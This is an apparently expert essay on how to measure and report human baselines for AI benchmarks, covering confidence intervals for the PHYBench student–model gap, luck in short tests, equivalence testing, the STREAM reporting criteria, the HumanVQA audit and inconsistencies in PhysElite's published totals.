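The students led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 points. Qiu and colleagues give standard errors of 2.1 points for the students and 1.97 for Gemini. These totals don't show how the marks compare question by question, so the calculation treats the two scores as independent. The standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 1.97²) = 2.9 points, and the 95% interval is about 19 to 31 points. Pairing the marks by question would make little difference, since a correlation of 0.2 between the students' marks and Gemini's would only reduce the standard error to 2.6.

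Qiu and colleagues use the same unpaired calculation to compare models with each other and report 90% confidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperforms OpenAI's o3. Both models answered the same 500 questions, so pairing could matter more here. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the confidence would be about 96%.

The students' standard error of 2.1 may be too small, because that figure is correct only if the 559 answers are independent. The table shows how the interval changes if the standard error is larger.

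| Assumption about the students | Human standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | 2.1 | 19 to 31 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 | 3.0 | 18 to 32 |
| Each student solves all of their problems or none | 5.4 | 14 to 36 |

The last row shows the result under the strongest clustering possible with equal workloads, where 559 answers give no more information than 81 independent ones. The interval is still far above zero.

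Gemini's standard error could also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If 1.97 is 60% too small, the correct value is 4.9, and with a human error of 3.0 the interval is again 14 to 36. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the students' lead.

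### Errors that no interval includes

Greenland and colleagues call confidence intervals "only a best-case measure" of uncertainty, because they depend on a statistical model that may be wrong. All the intervals above assume the marking was correct. If the program rejected correct answers from Gemini more often than from the students, the measured gap is too large, and adding participants wouldn't reveal the error.

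The next table again assumes that the program's only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. It shows how often the program must have rejected Gemini's correct answers for the true gap to be zero.

| Students' correct answers rejected | Students' true accuracy | Gemini's correct answers rejected, if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 40% |
| 10% | 69% | 46% |
| 20% | 77% | 52% |

Rates this high are possible, since the audit by Ansari and colleagues implies a rate of at least 41% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.

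An error analysis by Qiu and colleagues is some evidence against such a high rate for the models of 2025. They located the first mistake in each of seven models' solutions to 50 problems, such as assuming that angular momentum is conserved when a magnetic field exerts a torque. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% of these problems right, so 30 of its solutions were rejected. If the true gap were zero, about two in five of the rejected solutions, or 12 of the 30, would have been correct. Anyone looking for the mistakes in 12 correct solutions would probably have noticed that the marking was wrong.

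The students were probably ahead in April 2025, but the size of their lead is much less certain than "19 to 31 points" suggests. Re-marking both sets of stored answers would reduce that uncertainty far more than recruiting another 81 students.

### Luck in individual scores

Each student's own score rests on only about seven answers. Imagine 81 identical solvers, each with a 61.9% chance of getting any question right, who each receive seven random questions. Luck alone would spread out their scores:

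| Correct out of seven | Score | Share of solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% to 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 43% | 17% |
| 4 | 57% | 28% |
| 5 | 71% | 28% |
| 6 | 86% | 15% |
| 7 | 100% | 3% |

The upper quartile of these scores is five out of seven, or 71.4%, and about 8% of the solvers score below 30%. The published figures for the students are 71.4% and under 10%. Since a group of equally skilled solvers would produce the same figures, the published figures are not evidence that PHYBench's experts differ in skill. They don't prove that the experts are equally good either, because small differences would be hard to detect in such short tests.

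A model scoring 68% would be better than all of the identical solvers, even though its score is below 71.4%. None of these solvers is a strong expert, so the 71.4% does not represent a strong expert's level, and a score of 68% does not place the model between an average expert and a strong one.

Claims that a model "beats 80% of experts" have the same weakness. Any model either beats all of the identical solvers in skill or none of them, but a comparison of scores gives different answers:

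| Model's accuracy | Solvers with a lower score | Solvers with less skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | None |
| 60% | 54% | None |
| 72% | 82% | All |
| 86% | 97% | All |

The percentage of solvers a model beats can also jump with a small gain in accuracy. A model with 71% accuracy beats 54% of the solvers, but at 72% it would beat 82% of them, because so many people scored exactly 71.4%.

Giving the model the same seven questions as each person makes the comparison fairer, but luck then affects both scores. A model exactly as skilled as the solvers would score higher than 39% of them, tie with 22% and lose to 39%. Counting ties as wins would raise its win rate to 61%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 beat 94% of the experts, which is too far above half for luck alone to explain. The exact percentage would probably change with longer sets of questions.

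The "best human" is the most misleading reference on a short test. If 81 people each have a 62% chance of solving any given question, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets all seven questions right. A benchmark could then report that the best human scored 100% and remains ahead of every model, even though nobody in the group can be expected to solve more than 62% of new questions.

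Longer tests reduce the problem. Under the earlier assumption that differences between people make up 10% of the variation in single answers, skill accounts for 44% of the variation in seven-question scores, 77% with 30 questions per person, and 90% with 80. At half an hour each, 30 questions take 15 hours, so a team would probably test only a few people this way. A quicker option is to retest the top scorers on new questions and use only the second score. Under the same assumption, someone who got seven out of seven should expect to score about 79% the second time.

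Olympiad results are easier to interpret because everyone takes the same exam. A model that outscores this year's winner did better on that exam, but it wouldn't necessarily beat the same person next year.

### Below, level or above

Researchers can claim that a model scores below a group of people if the whole interval for the gap is above zero, and that it scores above them if the whole interval is below zero. Claiming that the two are level takes more evidence, because an interval that includes zero may just be wide. If a small study finds a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 5.6, the interval runs from −6 to 16. Reporting that the model is "on par with experts" would be wrong, since the experts could be 16 points ahead.

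To show that two scores are level, researchers have to choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in people's favour, and the other checks the same for a gap in the model's favour. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

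| 90% interval for the gap | What it shows with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| −3 to 4 | The model is level with the group |
| 1 to 4 | The model is slightly below the group, but by too little to matter |
| 3 to 11 | The model is below the group, perhaps by too little to matter |
| −6 to 8 | Nothing definite |

The margin needs a reason from outside the data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a primer on these tests, gives the example of a treatment that changes the amount of a protein by less than 5%, which a biologist might consider unimportant. For a physics benchmark, the margin could be the usual difference between gold and silver medallists, if someone has measured it. Researchers should write the margin down before they see any scores, because afterwards it is easy to justify whatever margin the interval fits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*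 fixes its margins in advance when testing language models.

Showing that scores are level also requires a large study. With PHYBench's standard error of 2.9 points, the 90% interval extends 4.7 points either side of the observed gap. To show that the model and the students are within 5 points of each other, the observed gap would have to be under about 0.3 points, which is very unlikely even if they are equally good. A 10-point margin would allow an observed gap of up to about 5 points. For an 80% chance of showing that two equal scores are within 5 points, researchers need a standard error of about 1.7 points.

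Each of these claims holds only for the people tested and the conditions they worked under. A careful claim based on PHYBench would be that, under the benchmark's own marking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 to 31 points below physics students at Peking University who had three hours for eight problems. The shorter claim "AI trails human experts in physics" leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to check it.

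### How a human score ages

The 81 students' 2025 score of 61.9% will change only if someone re-marks their answers, but the gap between students and models goes out of date with each new model. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) introduced 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level, and reported that the research-level ones were "mostly unsolved". By September 2026, the best models were scoring around 90% on PHYBench's sound questions, according to the audit.

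Comparing a new model with an old human score is riskier than the original comparison, because the questions may have entered the new model's training data and testers may have changed how they mark answers.

A human baseline needs a date, just as model scores do, because the way experts work changes too. A physicist in 2025 might have solved a hard problem alone, but many physicists now work with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as code and web search. An unaided score still measures what people can do by themselves, but it no longer shows how well they do at work.

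### When no panel can take the test

For *TheoPhysEval*, a benchmark from October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialities considerably longer. Each answer is a number or a short list that is hard to guess. Most contributors changed the setting of a calculation they had already published, for example by moving a problem about black holes from five dimensions to four. The collection contains no important open problems, because the organisers advised contributors to publish such results directly.

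The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, for under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and Astra solved those same 46 plus three more. Each agent ran once, and the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's 98% is about 90% to nearly 100%. If the two agents were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same agent a quarter of the time, so these results don't establish that Astra is better.

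TheoPhysEval has no human baseline in the usual sense. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and an expert might struggle to cover even one of the eleven themes. A panel would need a different specialist for almost every problem, and the obvious choice would often be the person who wrote the problem.

Researchers can measure the experts' solution time instead. Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, needed about a day to adapt one of his earlier calculations to the black-hole problem. The team estimates that other experts would have needed several days because they would first have had to reconstruct the original work. An author's time is therefore a low estimate of how long anyone else would need. Most of the times in TheoPhysEval are estimates, but a future project could ask contributors to log their hours before any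 model is given the problem. Researchers could then report a model's accuracy on problems that took experts two hours, a day or a week. These results would support a claim about how much expert work a model can do, but not a claim that it is more accurate than the experts.

The problem authors' own answers can serve as the human attempts when measuring accuracy, but on TheoPhysEval some of those answers turned out to be wrong. According to Raju, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Astra initially scored in the high eighties. When the team looked into its apparent mistakes, several contributors found subtle errors in their own calculations, and Astra's score rose to 98% as they corrected these errors.

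Astra's rise from about 88% to 98% on 50 problems means that about five reference answers changed. If the other 45 were right, the contributors' first answers were about 90% accurate, compared with 98% for Astra. The one problem Astra missed asked for the equation behind a given curve, and its contributor had started from the equation. Astra and the contributors therefore disagreed on six problems, and Astra was right on five of them. Two equally accurate solvers would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that Astra was more accurate than the contributors. Some contributors also used AI to solve their problems, so the comparison isn't purely between people and a model.

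The corrections came from disagreements with the models, and the authors knew which answer was whose. An author may too easily accept the answer of a model with a strong reputation, or defend a wrong answer out of pride. If author and model made the same mistake, nothing prompted a second look. In blind adjudication, another physicist receives both answers and derivations in the same format, without names, and decides which answer, if either, is right. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of problems on which author and model agree. This takes far less time than a panel, because only the disputed problems and the sample need another expert.

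Blind adjudication would also help with unclear questions. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not specify a convention, and their answer key accepts the conventions the agents used. A person who used a different but equally valid convention would be marked wrong unless someone checked the answer by hand.

Unsolved problems don't even have an author's answer. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 of them from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra again did best, with judges accepting 14.0% of its solutions on average. People score zero by definition, because solved problems were not eligible. The 14-point difference therefore does not measure how well a mathematician would do with a month to work on the same problem.

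## What a published baseline should report

Qiu and colleagues don't say which variation the ± 2.1 on the PHYBench students' score covers, though one more sentence would have been enough to explain it. Each omission from a published baseline can hide a particular error.

| What to report | Error that could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Target population | Readers apply the score to people it doesn't represent, such as all physicists |
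| Recruitment channel | The volunteers were unusually well practised, or had helped to write the questions |
| Exclusions | Researchers dropped low scorers after seeing their results |
| Conditions | People had less time or fewer tools than the model, or more |
| Marking | The marker rejected more correct answers from one side than from the other |
| Coverage table | People answered mostly easy questions |
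| Weights | The human and model totals average the questions differently |
| Resampling unit | The interval ignores differences between participants |
| Meaning of ± | Readers mistake one standard error for a 95% margin, which is about twice as wide |

A published baseline should include the coverage table, the weights and the resampling unit so that readers can recompute the score and its interval. It should also state the recruitment channel and the time limit, because readers can't work these out themselves and either may be a good reason to reject the baseline.

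*HumanVQA*, which tested people on questions about images, accounts for its exclusions well. In its online study, 153 people started. The researchers rejected 33 who didn't finish within 140 minutes and set aside 20 from a pilot, which left 100. Readers can see that the time limit excluded more than a fifth of those who started. If those 33 had scored 10 points below the others, including them would have lowered the average by about two points.

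*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a study of people answering questions with and without assistance, kept 416 of 422 contributors in its analysis. But the researchers have no complete counts of how many people they recruited, how many withdrew and how many they rejected. They also don't know who used the internet, since most of the instructions they inspected didn't mention web search. Reporting this is useful because readers then know not to treat the unassisted scores as closed-book scores.

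A full account needn't be long. This invented example covers everything in the table except the coverage table itself, which belongs in a data file:

> The target population was national physics olympiad gold medallists of 2022 to 2025, and the team invited 200 of them at random from the published list. Of these, 64 accepted, 3 withdrew, and the team excluded 1 who had seen a question. The remaining 60 each had three hours to answer eight questions in a supervised room, with a calculator but no books, web or AI. Two markers judged human and model answers together without knowing which were which. Each of the 240 questions received two human answers. Mean human accuracy, counting every question equally, was 58 ± 2.9%, where ± is one standard error from 10,000 resamples of participants.

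### The STREAM criteria

AI companies publish the results of safety tests on new models in model reports, also called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how these reports should describe tests of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five of the standard's 28 criteria concern baselines, and each has a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit.

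| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and fields of expertise | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the researchers motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
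| No baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: substitute | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The model report should include the baseline details, even if another organisation tested the participants. Otherwise readers would have to search several papers to find out who counted as an expert.

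The standard covers how a study is reported, not how well it was done, so a company could test three employees, describe them frankly and earn full credit. A report can also meet the standard without giving readers enough information to recompute a score. If people answered only a subset of the questions, the report has to disclose that, but it doesn't have to include a coverage table or weights. It has to include an interval but not the resampling unit. In their own sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 imaginary experts who average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, but don't specify whether the interval accounts for the choice of experts, the choice of questions or both.

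McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the same considerations to apply in other fields. By these criteria, PHYBench would meet the minimum for participants and results but not for conditions, because Qiu and colleagues don't say whether the students could use books, calculators or the web.

A model report that omits a human baseline can give one of two main reasons. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative because the questions are trivial for people or weaker models are already far ahead of experts. The second reason is becoming common. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model scored higher than any human expert on each of the organisation's knowledge benchmarks. A new expert panel would add little there, but quoting the old human score takes only one line and shows readers how far ahead the model is.

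A panel of specialists can set thresholds of concern to use in place of human scores. A developer whose model is behind the leading ones can instead compare it with a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that when such comparisons are repeated, each new model can look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of ability becomes worrying.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

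*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum on at least one benchmark, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit.

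Individual benchmarks did much worse. The best-documented benchmark in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The o3 and Claude reports gave the experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals, while the Gemini report gave intervals but no human scores. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results for six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of the Gemini report couldn't have known this.

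Reed and colleagues point out that even in that comparison, the virologists had to pick out every correct option in a list, while Gemini only had to choose a single correct answer. Another model, o3, scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one, so its lead over the virologists' 22.1% was either 37 or 22 points, depending on the version. The questions in the two versions also differed slightly, so the format may not account for the whole difference. STREAM's rule about disclosing differences between the tests would cover this mismatch.

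Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and acknowledge that others might rate the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. Three reports from one season can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much wider assessment, suggests that poor documentation is normal. It covers about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation sought, and about 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. Much of the collection was automated, so some of the missing details may exist in places the software didn't find. The assessment also covers evaluation in general and doesn't report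 how often human baselines are complete.

### The HumanVQA audit

*HumanVQA* audits human baselines in the papers behind 101 benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. All of the benchmarks come from one popular testing toolkit, as it stood in January 2026. A language model located the relevant passages, and one researcher checked every entry against the source paper.

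| What the report contained | Reports, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| A human baseline | 49 |
| A human score | 47 |
| A human score and the number of participants | 19 |
| A time limit for participants | 1 |
| The screen resolution | 1 |

According to the published figures, 28 of the 47 reports with a score didn't state how many people took the test, which leaves 19 that did. The audit describes this as a gap in documentation, not as evidence of careless studies. Some of the researchers may have controlled the viewing time strictly without reporting it.

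An experiment in the same paper shows why the missing details matter. People answered the same questions after seeing each image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after the image. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across these conditions, and the largest difference in any part of the results was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and took as long as they liked.

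The audit's findings about reporting probably carry over to science benchmarks better than the 24 points do. PHYBench gives the number of students but not the tools they could use, and SciPredict gives its experts' qualifications as percentages without the number of people. Two examples are too few to justify quoting the audit's percentages for science benchmarks. In a physics problem that takes half an hour, the closest equivalents to an 80-millisecond glimpse are the time limit and the permitted tools. Researchers could measure the effect of such conditions, for example by giving half the participants 20 minutes per problem and the other half 45.

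Baselines also differ in purpose. Of the 47 human scores in the audit, 40 were above 70%, and many such scores serve mainly to show that people can do the task. Missing details weaken that claim only slightly. They matter far more when a paper reports that experts outscore a model by 15 points, because a different time limit could change that gap substantially.

### Checking PhysElite's totals

Readers can sometimes test a baseline with nothing but its published tables. Xu and colleagues give PhysElite scores for five subjects, the number of problems in each, and a total. They average across problems, so if each problem belongs to one subject, weighting the subject scores by the number of problems should reproduce the total. For the students, the calculation is

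(6,739 × 47.6 + 2,811 × 42.3 + 824 × 57.3 + 652 × 51.7 + 560 × 54.2) / 11,586 = 47.6%

| | Problems | Students (%) | Grok-4.2 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 6,739 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 9.1 |
| Electromagnetism | 2,811 | 42.3 | 26.6 | 6.2 |
| Optics | 824 | 57.3 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Thermodynamics | 652 | 51.7 | 35.4 | 11.1 |
| Modern physics | 560 | 54.2 | 33.0 | 9.1 |
| Recomputed total | 11,586 | 47.6 | 31.6 | 8.3 |
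| Published total | | 48.5 | 33.7 | 9.8 |

Rounding can't explain the differences, because it could shift a recomputed total by only 0.05 points. The published totals must therefore use other weights, but no single set of weights for the five subjects fits them all. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's published total of 9.8% is higher than its score in every subject except thermodynamics. A weighted average could reach 9.8% only if thermodynamics counted for about 30% or more of the total, although it supplies under 6% of the problems. Any such weights would give the students at least 48.7%, which is above their published total of 48.5%.

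Some problems may count towards more than one subject. Xu and colleagues write in one appendix that each problem has one or more subject labels and in another that it has exactly one. One of their printed examples has two, modern physics and mechanics. If a hard problem with two labels lowers two subject scores but counts only once in the total, the total will be higher than the subject scores suggest. The published total is higher than the recomputed one for the students and for 17 of the 18 models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

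The discrepancy hardly affects the main result, since the students lead Grok-4.2 by 14.8 points with the published totals and 15.9 with the recomputed ones. It would matter if the scores were close. *RAIL* avoids the problem by stating that its human total is the plain average of five broad abilities and that it calculates the model totals the same way.

### Releasing the answers

The best way to make a baseline checkable is to publish a file with one row per answer. PHYBench's would have only 559 rows. *HumanVQA* is a good example. It plans to release all 35,136 human answers, each with an anonymous participant code, the viewing condition, whether the answer was correct and how long it took. It will give identifiers for images it can't legally redistribute.

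Hard science benchmarks have two further difficulties, which are small groups of well-known people and secret reference answers.

| Field in the file | What readers can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participant code | Resample participants | Someone recognises a person's set of questions |
| Question code, subject and difficulty | Check coverage and change the weights | Someone works out which question it is |
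| Mark | Recompute the score | Embarrassment, if the person is identifiable |
| Medal, year and university | Compare the sample with the target population | Identifies the person |
| Final answer | Mark it again | Reveals a secret reference answer |

Readers could identify medallists even without their names, because olympiad results are public. If PHYBench's 50 gold medallists were spread evenly over four years of study, there would be about 12 in each year, and reporting both year and home province would identify many of them. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested three groups of 12 people and recorded only each person's age and group, which it reports in aggregate. For a physics baseline, it would usually be enough to label each person "gold medallist" or "other".

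The questions can also identify people. PHYBench has about one answer per question, so a classmate who remembers one problem a student attempted could probably find all of that student's marks. Organisers can replace the question numbers with random codes and publish the models' marks under the same codes, so readers can still pair human and model marks. They shouldn't give each participant a new code for every question, because then nobody could resample participants. If even a random participant code is too risky, the organisers can instead publish the standard error for each resampling unit and the intraclass correlation. They should also ask for consent to the release before the test, when people can still decline to take part.

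When a benchmark keeps its reference answers private, publishing the students' marks is much safer than publishing their answers. PHYBench keeps the reference answers to 400 of its 500 questions private. If the students' answers were spread evenly across the questions, the correct ones would reveal the solutions to about 260 of those 400. The marks alone would let readers recompute the 61.9% human baseline, test other weights and resample the students, but readers couldn't check the marking.

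The organisers could allow that check by giving the full answers to an independent body. STREAM similarly recommends that a third party see any details that are too dangerous to publish, and that the model report include the third party's statement. For a human baseline, the third party could re-mark a random sample of the human and model answers and publish the error rate for each set.
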